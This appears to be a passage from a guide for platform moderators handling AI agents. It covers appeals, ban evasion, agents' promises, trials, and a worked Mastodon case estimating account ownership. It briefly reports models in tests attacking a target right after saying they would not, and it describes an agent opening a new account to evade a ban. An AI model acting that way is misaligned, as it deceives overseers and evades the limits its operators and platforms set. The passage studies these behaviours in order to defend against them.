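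The right to appeal is of little use if appealing can lengthen a ban. People who have been wrongly blocked have the most reason to appeal, so they would suffer most.

When appealing takes some effort, an appeal can count in the person's favour. In the earlier example of 1,000 bans, 5% of all bans were wrong, compared with 40% of those appealed. Once software appeals for everyone, the moderator can't infer anything from the fact that someone appealed.

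So the act of appealing should not count against anyone, but what an appeal contains can, as can other conduct after the block.

| Conduct after the block | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| One appeal, even a combative one | Do not hold it against the appellant |
| False statements or threats in an appeal | Count them against the appellant |
| Many repeated appeals | Close the appeal channel for a while, but do not extend the block |
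| Criticism on a blog | Ignore it unless it harasses or threatens someone |
| Silence | Give it little weight, since the agent may simply not have run |
| The operator repairs the damage | Count it in the operator's favour |
| A new account during the ban | Close it and consider stricter measures |

Evasion can justify stricter measures even if the moderator hasn't determined whether the agent has goals. The moderator needs to establish only that a ban was in force and that the same person or organisation controls the new account. The site needs protection from a retry loop that opens accounts as much as from an agent determined to get its article published. Some rules apply even when there is no ban. Under GitHub's terms, a second free machine account exceeds the limit regardless of its purpose.

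The agent's goals matter when the moderator chooses a measure. If a loop is opening the accounts, closing the sign-up route it uses should be enough, but if the agent is looking for other ways in, the moderator also has to watch for those.

### What is an agent's promise worth?

A promise to follow the rules means less from an agent than from a person, and very little unless something outside the conversation enforces it. The agent may have no record of the promise in the next session, and its operator can change its instructions or replace the model at any time. An agent that does keep the record may still break the promise. In tests, models have attacked a target just after saying they should leave it alone.

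An AI agent's promise can be more reliable than a person's if it is enforced. If an agent promises to stop editing articles and the operator removes its editing tool, it can't start again in a moment of anger, as a person might. The platform can sometimes enforce the promise itself, for example by blocking the account from articles but not from talk pages. Moderators should therefore ask the operator what has changed in the setup, and pay little attention to how sorry the agent sounds.

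A supervised trial gives better evidence than a promise, but a short trial still leaves much doubt. If an agent makes 50 edits without breaking a rule, its true rate of violations could still plausibly be as high as 6%. The result also applies only to the agent that took the trial. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators may make small changes to an approved bot but should discuss larger ones first. Moderators could likewise end an agreement with an operator who changes the agent's model or main instructions without telling them.

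### A case from start to finish

This case is invented, though it begins much like the one jaz described. On Monday at 10:00, a moderator on a volunteer-run Mastodon server suspends an account that has posted 40 links to one website in an hour. At 10:03, the account appeals in fluent prose, arguing that the server's rules prohibit copied content but not links. At 10:05, the help line receives an email with the same argument. On Wednesday, a new account with a similar profile starts posting links to the same website.

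On Monday, a second moderator reads the appeal. She checks that the suspension notice reached the account and gave the reason, then looks for the rule. The server does prohibit bulk posting, so the suspension is justified by the posts alone, whether a person or a machine wrote them. The email came before anyone had answered the appeal, so it was not a reaction to a refusal. She treats the two as a single appeal and replies with four questions:

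- Is the account automated, wholly or partly?
- Who is responsible for it, and how can we reach them privately?
- What did we get wrong?
- What will change so that this doesn't happen again?

A person or an agent can answer these questions in a couple of minutes, but the moderator can check the answer about who is responsible by writing to the person named.

She also starts a log, which should contain:

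- the notice, the version of the rule it cited and the time the account received it
- every appeal and email, with its time and the reply
- every action the account attempted after the notice, including those that failed
- the evidence linking any new account to the old one
- every message to the operator

Network addresses need more care because they can identify people. Wikipedia gives temporary accounts to people who edit without registering. Moderators may use the addresses behind those accounts only to deal with vandalism, harassment, spam and other abuse, according to *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* (Sifaoui, 2025). A small server could adopt the same limit, record who looked up each address and delete the addresses after a few months.

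When the new account appears on Wednesday, the moderator has to estimate whether it has the same owner. Suppose she starts with a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. The similar writing style is only twice as likely if the owner is the same, because many people use the same models. Links to the same website are ten times as likely. Together these raise the odds to 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%.

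That is too uncertain to justify a suspension. She limits the new account, so that only its followers see its posts, and sends it the same questions. She also writes to the contact address on the website, because she wants to hear from the operator before doing anything permanent. If the account had been causing serious damage, she would have suspended it first and written afterwards.

The moderator then sees in the server's records that both accounts log in from the same home network, which she considers 50 times as likely if they have the same owner as if they don't. Her estimate that they do rises to 98%, and she suspends the new account for evasion. She doesn't know whether the operator or the agent opened it, but she doesn't need to know that to suspend it.

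Suppose the website's owner replies on Thursday that she told an agent to promote her site and didn't know it had opened a second account. The moderator keeps that account closed and offers her a trial with one labelled account, a limit of five posts a day and no ability to register accounts. If nobody had replied, both accounts would have stayed suspended, and the moderator would have read further appeals only if they contained new facts.

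Suppose instead that the owner is a beekeeper who posted the links herself and had a chatbot polish her English, and the second account belongs to her sister, who lives in the same house and helps with the website. In that case, the 98% estimate was too high because it was calculated as if the shared website and the shared network were independent clues, when the family explains both.

The beekeeper should not have to write less well to prove that she is human. The moderator could let her choose among options such as a short phone call, a message posted on her website or confirmation from a member who knows her. An identity document should never be the only option. Her suspension for bulk posting can last as long as anyone else's would, because it never depended on her being a machine. On a server that bans all automated accounts, mistaking her for a machine would have decided the case, so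 moderators there need stronger evidence before they act.

The moderator restores the sister's account, apologises and removes the notes labelling the accounts as bots. If she has warned other servers about the accounts, she should write to them to correct the warning, because they may have blocked both women.
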